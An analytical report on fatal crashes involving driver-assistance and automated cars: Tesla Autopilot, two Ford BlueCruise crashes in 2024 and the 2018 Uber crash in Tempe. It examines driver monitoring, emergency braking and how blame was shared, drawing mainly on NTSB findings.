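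Some Tesla drivers evidently sleep at the wheel. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter citing 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas. Such videos show behaviour that the crash logs don't record, but they can't establish how common it is, because people film and share unusual behaviour.

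### Tesla's position

Tesla holds that the driver is responsible. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the driver as the car's operator, who must keep both hands on the wheel, watch the road and intervene when necessary. The company agreed to recall about two million cars for a software update, but wrote that it did so to resolve the inquiry, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse in certain circumstances.

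NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". Both agreed that stronger controls were needed, but they were further apart than that wording suggests. The dispute continued after the recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, spread across the same three groups.

Tesla also argues that Autopilot prevents far more harm than it causes. VnExpress reported that in December 2023 the company said Autopilot was about ten times safer than the US average and five times safer than a Tesla without it. In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), Tesla called the supporting data "incontrovertible" and said withholding the technology from more people would be morally indefensible. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision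 Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*.

Tesla's data are much more open to dispute than the company suggests. Electrek (2025), a news site that covers electric cars, points out that Tesla counts only crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, and does not publish the number of crashes and miles behind its figures. Drivers also use Autopilot mainly on limited-access highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Lennox and colleagues still found a lower crash rate with Autopilot after adjusting for road type, so Tesla may be right that the rate is lower, if not about how much lower.

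A low crash rate would not contradict NHTSA's findings. Autopilot could prevent many crashes by keeping cars in their lanes and at a safe distance, even though its weak attention check failed to prevent others that drivers had five or ten seconds to avoid.

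## Two fatal Ford crashes with a camera watching the driver

NHTSA and the NTSB faulted Autopilot for checking drivers' hands rather than where they were looking. Ford's BlueCruise, launched in 2021, uses a camera to track the driver's eyes. According to the NTSB, Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated it favourably against other makers' Level 2 systems. In two crashes eight days apart in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total. In both cars, the monitoring system classified the driver as attentive throughout the five seconds before impact.

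### How the BlueCruise timer works

BlueCruise's hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph on limited-access highways that Ford has mapped and approved. Its hands-on mode works on most other roads with clear lane markings, and in that mode the car checks for torque on the steering wheel as well as monitoring the driver's eyes with a camera. Both cars were in hands-free mode, so the camera was the only check on the driver.

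The software sorts the driver's gaze into zones, and only the windshield counts as looking at the road. If the driver looks away from it for five seconds straight, the car issues an alert.

The alert is normally a message on the instrument panel with a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument panel, the message appears alone and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car gives a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

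A look at the windshield resets the timer, and 0.2 seconds is usually long enough. A driver could therefore spend nine-tenths of a trip looking at the central screen without triggering an alert, as long as no single look lasted five seconds.

Ford did not design the camera system to detect sleepiness or impairment. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from uneven steering, but it works only while the driver is steering.

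### San Antonio, February 2024

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, with BlueCruise holding the car at just under 75 mph in the centre lane. A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. Its driver, who died in the crash, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times Texas's legal limit. The NTSB could not determine why he had stopped.

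The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Even so, it is harder at night to recognise that a car ahead has stopped, because the main clue is that the car appears to grow, and drivers don't expect a stopped car on a nearly empty highway. But another driver, in a car without cruise control, had come upon the Honda between 5 and 15 seconds earlier and changed lanes just in time.

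The Ford driver received two alerts for looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each came after he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. He was therefore already looking away when the Honda came into view, and he kept looking away for about four more seconds. He must then have looked at the road at least briefly, because the alert stopped.

The camera's module recorded the last five seconds. The distances below assume a steady 74.7 mph.

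| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Length of look | Distance to the Honda at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 548 feet |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 394 feet |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 351 feet |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 175 feet |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 131 feet |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 22 feet |

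He looked at the road for one second out of five. Only his first look came early enough for braking to make much difference. If he had recognised the danger immediately and taken 1.5 seconds to react, hard braking would have cut the impact speed to about 28 mph. Research that the NTSB cites puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash at about 76% at 74 mph, but below 1% at 39 mph. By his second look, he was so close that the brakes would barely have come on before impact.

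Drivers can't reliably spot something unexpected in a 0.4-second look. In one laboratory study that the NTSB describes, people watched very brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The San Antonio driver's account to police is consistent with this. He said, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The NTSB estimates that he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds in the last 30. It adds the four seconds in the table to the five or eight seconds before each alert:

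4 + 5 + 5 = 14 seconds, or 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 seconds

That total covers slightly more than the final 30 seconds, because the look that triggered the first alert began 34 to 37 seconds before impact. Most of that look came before the final 30 seconds, and without that part the total is 10 to 13 seconds. Both totals omit any shorter looks away between the alerts, for which the NTSB gives no figures, so the driver could have looked away for longer.

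### Why the system classified him as attentive

None of his last three looks at the screen came close to five seconds, and each look at the road was long enough to reset the timer. The system therefore classified him as not distracted throughout that period, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices, but he looked at the road too little in between.

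The NTSB concluded that a timer that resets so easily does not effectively limit visual distraction. The criticism is fair, but the reset rule alone probably did not cause this crash. The driver received an alert eight seconds before impact, as intended, and at his speed he needed about four seconds to react and stop. The alert made him look up, but he did not keep watching the road.

The evidence of distraction is strong, because the camera data fit the driver's account of following directions. The NTSB also found that he relied too much on the automation. That is harder to prove, because people look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too. But he looked away for five seconds twice in about half a minute. Somebody steering by hand at 75 mph would travel about 550 feet in five seconds and would find it hard to look away for that long without drifting out of the lane. He had also owned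 the car from new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so unfamiliarity does not explain his behaviour.

### Philadelphia, March 2024

At 3.16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through a work zone where no crews were working. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai at 72 mph, killing the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Hyundai, and the Hyundai driver, who was getting out.

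Hands-free mode had been on for less than a minute and a half. Twenty-six seconds before impact, the system alerted the driver for looking away. Three seconds later it registered her eyes as back on the road, and it gave no further alert. A vigilance decrement is unlikely after so little time. The NTSB named several other explanations, with evidence of varying strength.

Alcohol is the best documented. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams per decilitre in her blood serum. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided by 1.2 and then added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 an hour:

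0.126 ÷ 1.2 + 3.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.14, or 0.126 ÷ 1.2 + 3.5 × 0.025 ≈ 0.19

Both results are well above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. The role of cannabis is much less certain. A laboratory found its active ingredient in her blood, but the amount could have come from recent use or, if she used cannabis frequently, from use long before the crash.

The evidence that she was using a phone is good but circumstantial, and rests mainly on the photograph of a dark object in her hand. The system had recorded her as looking at the windshield, so investigators tested it in November 2024 with a parked Mach-E and a stand-in driver. When he looked at a phone held as the photograph suggested, the system classified him as looking at the road.

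The camera could measure the direction of a driver's gaze but could not distinguish looking through the windshield from looking at an object between the driver and the windshield. The NTSB concluded that this limitation would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without triggering an alert. The test used only one stand-in driver, who was three inches taller than she was. It shows that the camera can make this error but does not establish what she was looking at that night.

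Of the findings about her, overreliance has the weakest support. The NTSB inferred it from the earlier alert and from how she seemed to be holding the phone, but never interviewed her and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode, which suggests she expected a lot from it. But someone that drunk might also pick up a phone in a car with no automation.

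The Ford's speed would have left even an attentive driver less time to react. The work zone's limit was 45 mph, and at that speed the 524-foot sight line would have given a driver 7.9 seconds instead of about 5. A car ahead of the Ford may have hidden the stopped vehicles for part of that time, but it had moved into the next lane by two seconds before impact, when the Ford was about 209 feet from the Hyundai.

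If the stopped cars came into view only then, an alert driver doing 45 mph who took 1.5 seconds to react and braked hard could have stopped in about 196 feet, just short of the Hyundai. The same driver doing 72 mph would have hit it at about 64 mph. The NTSB said that an attentive driver had adequate opportunity to respond, but it was referring to a driver travelling at the speed limit. It is uncertain whether an attentive driver could have responded in time at the Ford's actual speed.

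BlueCruise let her drive that fast. The car had a cruise control feature that adjusts to the speed limit, but the driver could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The Ford was 27 mph over, so the NTSB inferred that the feature was off. Even if it had been on and had read the work-zone signs correctly, it could have allowed 65 mph.

Alcohol alone cannot explain why BlueCruise drivers miss stopped cars, because the apparently sober San Antonio driver did not react either.

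### Would Euro NCAP's rules have warned them sooner?

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, awards points for detecting two patterns of looking away. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a long distraction as a single look away of three to four seconds, and a short distraction as a series of looks away that add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period. The car must warn the driver immediately in both cases.

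The short-distraction count ends only when the driver has watched the road long enough to take in the situation, which is two seconds according to the NTSB. Meeting these conditions earns points in a rating but is not legally required, and a carmaker may propose another way of detecting short distractions. The current rules are a useful comparison, although they took effect in January 2026, nearly two years after the crashes.

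In San Antonio, a three-second limit would have warned the driver two seconds before Ford's first message on each of his two long looks away. If he was looking at the instrument panel, which delays Ford's chime, the new warning would have come five seconds before the chime. The second warning would then have come 10 to 13 seconds before impact. Ford's own alert, though later, already left him about twice the time he needed to stop. None of his looks at the screen in the last five seconds lasted long enough to reach the three-second limit.

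The ten-second rule suits his pattern of short looks better, but whether it would have helped depends on whether he ever watched the road for two full seconds. The table includes only the looks away that appear in the car's data.

| Last time he watched the road for two seconds | When the looks away would have reached ten seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Before the first long look away | 8 to 14 seconds before impact |
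| Between the two long looks away | About 2.6 seconds before impact, or never |
| After the second alert | Never |

In the first case, the looks away before the two alerts alone add up to 10 to 16 seconds, so the rule would have triggered a warning no later than Ford's second alert. In the second case, the count restarts with the second long look. If that look lasted eight seconds, the driver's glances at the screen would have brought the total to ten seconds about 2.6 seconds before impact, too late to stop. If it lasted five, the total would have been nine seconds at impact. Other looks away that the data do not show could have triggered a warning earlier.

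He had 13 to 16 seconds between the two long looks away, plenty of time for a proper look at the road. So the ten-second rule might have given him a useful extra warning, but the published data are not enough to tell. The NTSB writes only that Ford's failure to count repeated short looks "may have been a factor".

Earlier alerts would have helped only if he had responded differently to them. He had already responded to one by looking up and then back at the screen. A car that kept warning him until he had watched the road for two seconds would have given him a much better chance of noticing the Honda. The protocol does not clearly guarantee such persistent warnings. It lets a car silence further distraction warnings for the rest of a trip once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided the car also responds to distraction in other ways, such as making its collision warnings more sensitive.

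Stricter timing can also trigger alerts during normal driving. Drivers have good reasons to look at mirrors and instruments, which can be close to things they should not be looking at. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) notes that systems unable to tell the two apart must apply the same three-second limit to both, which means more of these alerts. Seeing Machines sells monitoring technology and benefits if carmakers want more accurate cameras, but the problem is real. Drivers who get too many pointless alerts may stop taking them seriously.

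In Philadelphia, the three-second limit would have triggered the only alert two to five seconds earlier, about half a minute before the crash. Neither time limit would have helped much after that, because the system recorded the driver as looking at the road and so would not have started the timer.

Euro NCAP also awards points for detecting phone use, including when the phone is held near the top of the steering wheel. Such a system might have caught the Philadelphia driver, but the tests do not cover every position and the photograph does not show exactly where her phone was. Another category covers impairment by alcohol or drugs. The rules allow the car up to ten minutes of driving above 50 km/h (31 mph) to learn how the driver behaves. The Philadelphia driver had joined the highway only about three and a half miles before the crash, so a system that used the full ten minutes might not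 have been ready in time.

### Why the cars did not brake

Automatic emergency braking was on in both Fords but did not activate. In Philadelphia, the car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for anybody to respond. The data do not show whether the driver received it. There is no record of a warning request from San Antonio.

The system combines signals from radar and a camera. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects but can mistake a bridge or a road sign for a stopped vehicle. To avoid braking hard for no reason, Ford's system activates only when its confidence that the hazard is real reaches five on a scale from zero to five. In Philadelphia, it first detected the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero.

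Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors had previously detected that vehicle moving. Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid sudden false braking, which could endanger the traffic behind. In the owner's manual, Ford warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention this limit.

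Ford also said it would not expect the current generation of such braking systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to stop for it at highway speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the only reliable protection against hitting a stopped car on a fast road at night, and many owners probably did not know this.

The Mach-E had done well in safety organisations' braking tests, but those tests were run at much lower speeds than the crashes. For a stopped car ahead, the US government tested automatic braking at up to 25 mph and Euro NCAP at up to about 50 mph. The NTSB concluded that the crashes were probably beyond what the Fords' systems could handle, but that if the Philadelphia driver had been travelling at 45 mph, the systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or soften the impact.

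From September 2029, a new federal standard will require automatic emergency braking in most new cars to avoid a stopped car at up to 62 mph, including in the dark. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard sets no minimum for how much they must slow the car. The NTSB calculated that a car doing 74 mph, as in San Antonio, would still hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if its brakes came on at the distance needed to stop from 62. People inside the stopped car would probably survive that, but somebody standing beside it, like the Prius driver, would have much less protection.

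### The probable causes and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed as contributing factors the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been due to its driver being drunk.

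The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's use of alcohol, possibly with cannabis, and on distraction from probable phone use. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It also found that her speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise contributed to the crash.

The driver monitoring system appears in neither statement, although the NTSB criticised it at length elsewhere in its findings and asked Ford to improve it in new cars. In the Mountain View crash, by contrast, the NTSB had named Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor. The difference seems reasonable, because the San Antonio driver got an alert in time to stop and investigators could not prove that the Philadelphia driver was looking at a phone. The evidence shows that Ford's monitoring had serious gaps, but not that closing them would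 have prevented either crash.

In a statement published by ArcaMax, Ford spokesperson Amy Mast called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". That is misleading about San Antonio, where the only driver found to have been drinking was in the stopped Honda. Mast also said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The NTSB did not find that a BlueCruise part had broken, but it criticised how Ford had designed the system. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

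At the March 2026 hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, as Shepardson reported. NHTSA, which can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, said it still had three open investigations into BlueCruise.

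## The Uber test-car crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber prototype that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, behind the wheel. Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving car.

There is much more evidence about the driver's attention in this crash than in the Tesla and Ford crashes, because a camera in the Uber car filmed Vasquez for the whole trip. The car also logged how its software classified Herzberg as the car approached her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes both records.

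Uber was testing its ADS on an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe. Its cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the ADS driving. That night she was on her second lap, and the ADS had been driving without interruption for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had streetlights, and the speed limit was 45 mph.

Herzberg began crossing from a wide median with a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. Blood tests showed a high level of methamphetamine, which the NTSB thought might have impaired her perception and judgment.

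### How the software classified Herzberg

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then used the object's previous positions and the usual goal of that kind of object to predict where it would go. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

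Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's previous positions, so a person who had been walking across the road for three seconds became a new object with no history of movement. The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

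| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software | Safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | 44 mph | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | "Other", standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
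| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path; recognises an emergency and withholds braking | Looking down |
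| About 1 | 43 mph | Still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Switches off because the driver has taken over | Steers left |

Vasquez first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The sensors detected Herzberg more than four seconds before the software recognised any danger. During that time she was walking towards the car's lane, but the software repeatedly predicted that she would stand still or travel along the adjacent lane.

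### The second without braking

Uber had limited the ADS's braking to a maximum of 0.71 g and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and withheld braking for one second. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software used this second to check that the hazard was real and to look for another path. The safety driver was supposed to take over if the hazard was real.

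Uber said it had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. But the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the one-second delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Without the delay, the impact speed in Tempe would probably have fallen only from 39 mph to roughly 30. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at 0.71 g from that instant would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, but because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would have needed more than a second to reach 0.71 g.

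An alert at that point would also have come too late for most drivers, who need about 1.5 seconds to react. The software's failure to recognise the danger earlier did more harm than the one-second delay. Still, Uber had designed the car to leave the most urgent situations to the safety driver without alerting them. The NTSB concluded that testing was more dangerous because the car did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

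### What the safety driver was doing

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It happened on the first lap, on the same section of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

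The safety driver looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. Seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. Her last look down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

The cabin video shows her taking a phone out of a backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. Investigators found a slot there that could hold a phone where the driver could easily see it. According to records police obtained from streaming companies, her account streamed a television show continuously from 9.16 to 9.59 p.m., which covers the entire time on public roads and the crash at 9.58.

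Vasquez gave the NTSB a different account. She said that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which safety drivers noted unusual events. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes and it had displayed nothing that needed a response. It was also mounted above where she kept looking.

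The safety driver was very likely watching the programme rather than only listening to it, because the streaming records fit both the position of the phone and the direction of her gaze. The records alone can't confirm this, and the camera did not film the phone's screen. Still, the evidence of distraction is stronger than in any of the Tesla crashes the NTSB investigated.

Investigators found no evidence that the safety driver was fatigued. A police officer trained to recognise drug impairment examined her at the scene and saw no reason to test her. Uber's own policy required a drug test after a crash, but nobody asked her to take one, so the finding that she was not impaired rests on the officer's judgment.

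A vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for the safety driver's inattention, because she had put the phone in place before setting off and appeared to be using it before the car reached a public road. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, pointed to the 73 times she had completed the route without a crash.

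Complacency is a plausible explanation, because a safety driver who expected the car to make a serious mistake would be unlikely to look away for 26 seconds. But this is an inference, because investigators published nothing about how much she trusted the system. Complacency may explain why watching television felt safe to her, but she still chose to break a rule she had been taught.

### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

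NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. Tempe's police chief had initially said the crash would have been difficult to avoid. The video from the car's forward-facing cameras makes the road look much darker than it was, and Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact.

Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car at 5 mph towards an officer standing near the median in dark clothes with a bicycle. The officer at the wheel could see her from 637 feet. An ordinary driver would probably have to be closer to see her, because the officer knew what to look for and was driving slowly. Still, the test shows that Herzberg was visible in the dark more than two seconds before the crash.

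Nothing blocked the view of the pedestrian from 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 350 feet away. But the car was then coming out of a gentle curve, and drivers in a curve tend to watch their own lane. The NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, when she was 243 feet away and had just entered the lane next to the car's.

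At 44 mph, the car covered 64.5 feet per second. Police tests found that it could slow by 0.92 g on that road, or about 29.6 feet per second every second. The braking distance was therefore:

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would travel 97 feet before braking and need 167 feet in all to stop. The table below also shows slower reactions, including one of three seconds to allow for the extra delay that Dunn and colleagues described when automation fails unexpectedly.

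| When the driver notices Herzberg | Reacts in 1.5 s | Reacts in 2.5 s | Reacts in 3 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 seconds before impact, at 350 feet | Stops 183 feet short | Stops 118 feet short | Stops 86 feet short |
| 3.9 seconds before impact, at 243 feet | Stops 76 feet short | Stops 11 feet short | Hits her at about 24 mph |
| 2 seconds before impact, at about 124 feet | Hits her at about 34 mph | Hits her before braking | Hits her before braking |

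An attentive driver could therefore have stopped in most of these cases. The driver might also have steered around the pedestrian or slowed enough for her to get across. The damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, the direction she was walking, so even a short delay might have helped.

The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It calculated that the driver could have waited up to 3.5 seconds after the automated driving system detected Herzberg, or 1.9 seconds after the road straightened, before braking fully and still stopped in time. These limits seem slightly too strict, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. A braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one travelling at constant speed. Calculating from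 distances instead gives 4.3 and 2.7 seconds.

Visual Expert, a website about human factors, criticises the police reconstruction for ignoring evidence that people respond less well when supervising automation than when driving. The criticism is partly justified, because a driver who took three seconds to react could no longer have stopped in time after noticing Herzberg at the end of the curve. But Vasquez did not look at the road from about six seconds to one second before impact, which was a bigger problem than slow reactions.

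### How Uber supervised its safety drivers

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The person behind the wheel watched the road, while the one in the passenger seat recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to the driver. This let Uber run more cars. Vasquez had started training for the passenger-seat job and switched to driving alone in October 2017, about five months before the crash.

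The NTSB found that the change from two people in the car to one gave the driver more to do and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard. A driver is also much less likely to stream a television show with a colleague in the next seat. The change may have suited Vasquez, who liked to work nights and alone, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and the penalty under its rules was dismissal. It had cabin cameras to enforce the ban, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the ban. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

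Those 18 cases show that Uber knew before the crash that some of its safety drivers used phones. With so few checks, it probably missed others. Investigators found no evidence that anybody had reviewed video of Vasquez, and no colleague had reported her. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Nobody has established whether she had streamed shows on earlier trips.

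The car also had no system that alerted an inattentive driver in real time, although ordinary Teslas already had at least a crude check that the driver's hands were on the wheel. A three-second limit on looking away, like the one Euro NCAP now uses, would have triggered an alert about three seconds before impact, when the car was about 184 feet from Herzberg. That was barely enough distance for a driver with a normal reaction time to stop. Ford's five-second limit would have triggered an alert at about the moment Vasquez looked up.

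But seven of her looks away from the road in the last three minutes were long enough to trigger a three-second alert, so she would have received several warnings before the final one. If the system had also notified a supervisor, somebody might have called her before she reached Herzberg. Uber added an alert of this kind and restored the second crew member only after the crash.

### Volvo's emergency braking

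The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both were available when a person was driving, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its automated driving system was on, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other. The brakes were also not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems.

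Volvo later simulated how its own systems would have responded, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and braking began 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The car was also travelling at around 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Volvo's systems would probably have saved Herzberg's life even if Vasquez had never looked up.

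Uber had a sensible technical reason for switching off the Volvo's factory collision-avoidance systems, but its automated driving system (ADS) did not fully replace them. The ADS could not brake as hard, and it would not brake hard if that would only reduce the severity of an impact. The safety driver was therefore the only backup for hazards the software had interpreted incorrectly.

Uber also had good reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Its training course simulated such pedestrians with motorised dummies, and its safety drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. Uber's software was not designed to anticipate these pedestrians, yet the company later cut the number of people watching for them in each car from two to one.

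The NTSB traced these decisions to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and nobody whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations handled those duties but had no experience in safety management.

### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing safety drivers ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

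Arizona did not require companies that tested with a person in the car to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. In effect, the state accepted the safety driver's presence as a sufficient precaution, without asking how the company would make sure the driver was watching.

Landsberg thought that Uber's managers had become complacent too. In a separate statement, he wrote that the company had decided it did not need the second crew member because testing was going so well. Uber's explanation was that the tablet had made the job easier and the change would put more cars on the road. Both could be true, since a company that had seen more serious failures would probably have kept the second person. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in most of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

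### The prosecution

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash. This meant no civil court would set a precedent on who is liable when a self-driving car kills somebody (Fortune, 2018).

The criminal case took more than five years. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed it to Yavapai County because of a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year’s self-driving car death*. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's supervision eight months later.

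The case against Vasquez returned to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

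The plea settled her criminal responsibility without a jury trial, so no court has decided how much Uber's choices should have reduced her share of the blame. The company faced no criminal charge, and in 2020 it announced it would sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

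### The dispute over blame

Road-safety advocates criticised the decision to charge only the driver. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported experts' concern that it let her employer escape responsibility. Some scholars call a person in her position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its maker.

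Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had criticised Tesla's steering-wheel check, told NPR that the 2019 letter "doesn't exonerate Uber". Stanford CIS republished his comments as *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*. Smith also doubted that the letter showed much about how the law would treat other developers in future.

Visual Expert goes further and argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by explaining how badly people supervise automation and then agreeing with the police that Vasquez had caused the crash. But the two positions are compatible. Research on supervision explains why attention drifts during a dull task and gives companies a reason to expect lapses, but it does not show that watching television at the wheel is unavoidable. The order in which the NTSB lists the causes is also not a ranking of legal guilt.

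The evidence supports blaming both Vasquez and Uber. If Vasquez had been watching the road, she would probably have stopped in time. But automatic emergency braking would probably also have prevented the death, and a second crew member or regular reviews of cabin video might have stopped her from using the phone. Uber controlled every one of these safeguards except Vasquez's attention. Prosecuting only her therefore poorly reflected the causes of the crash, even though the case against her was strong.

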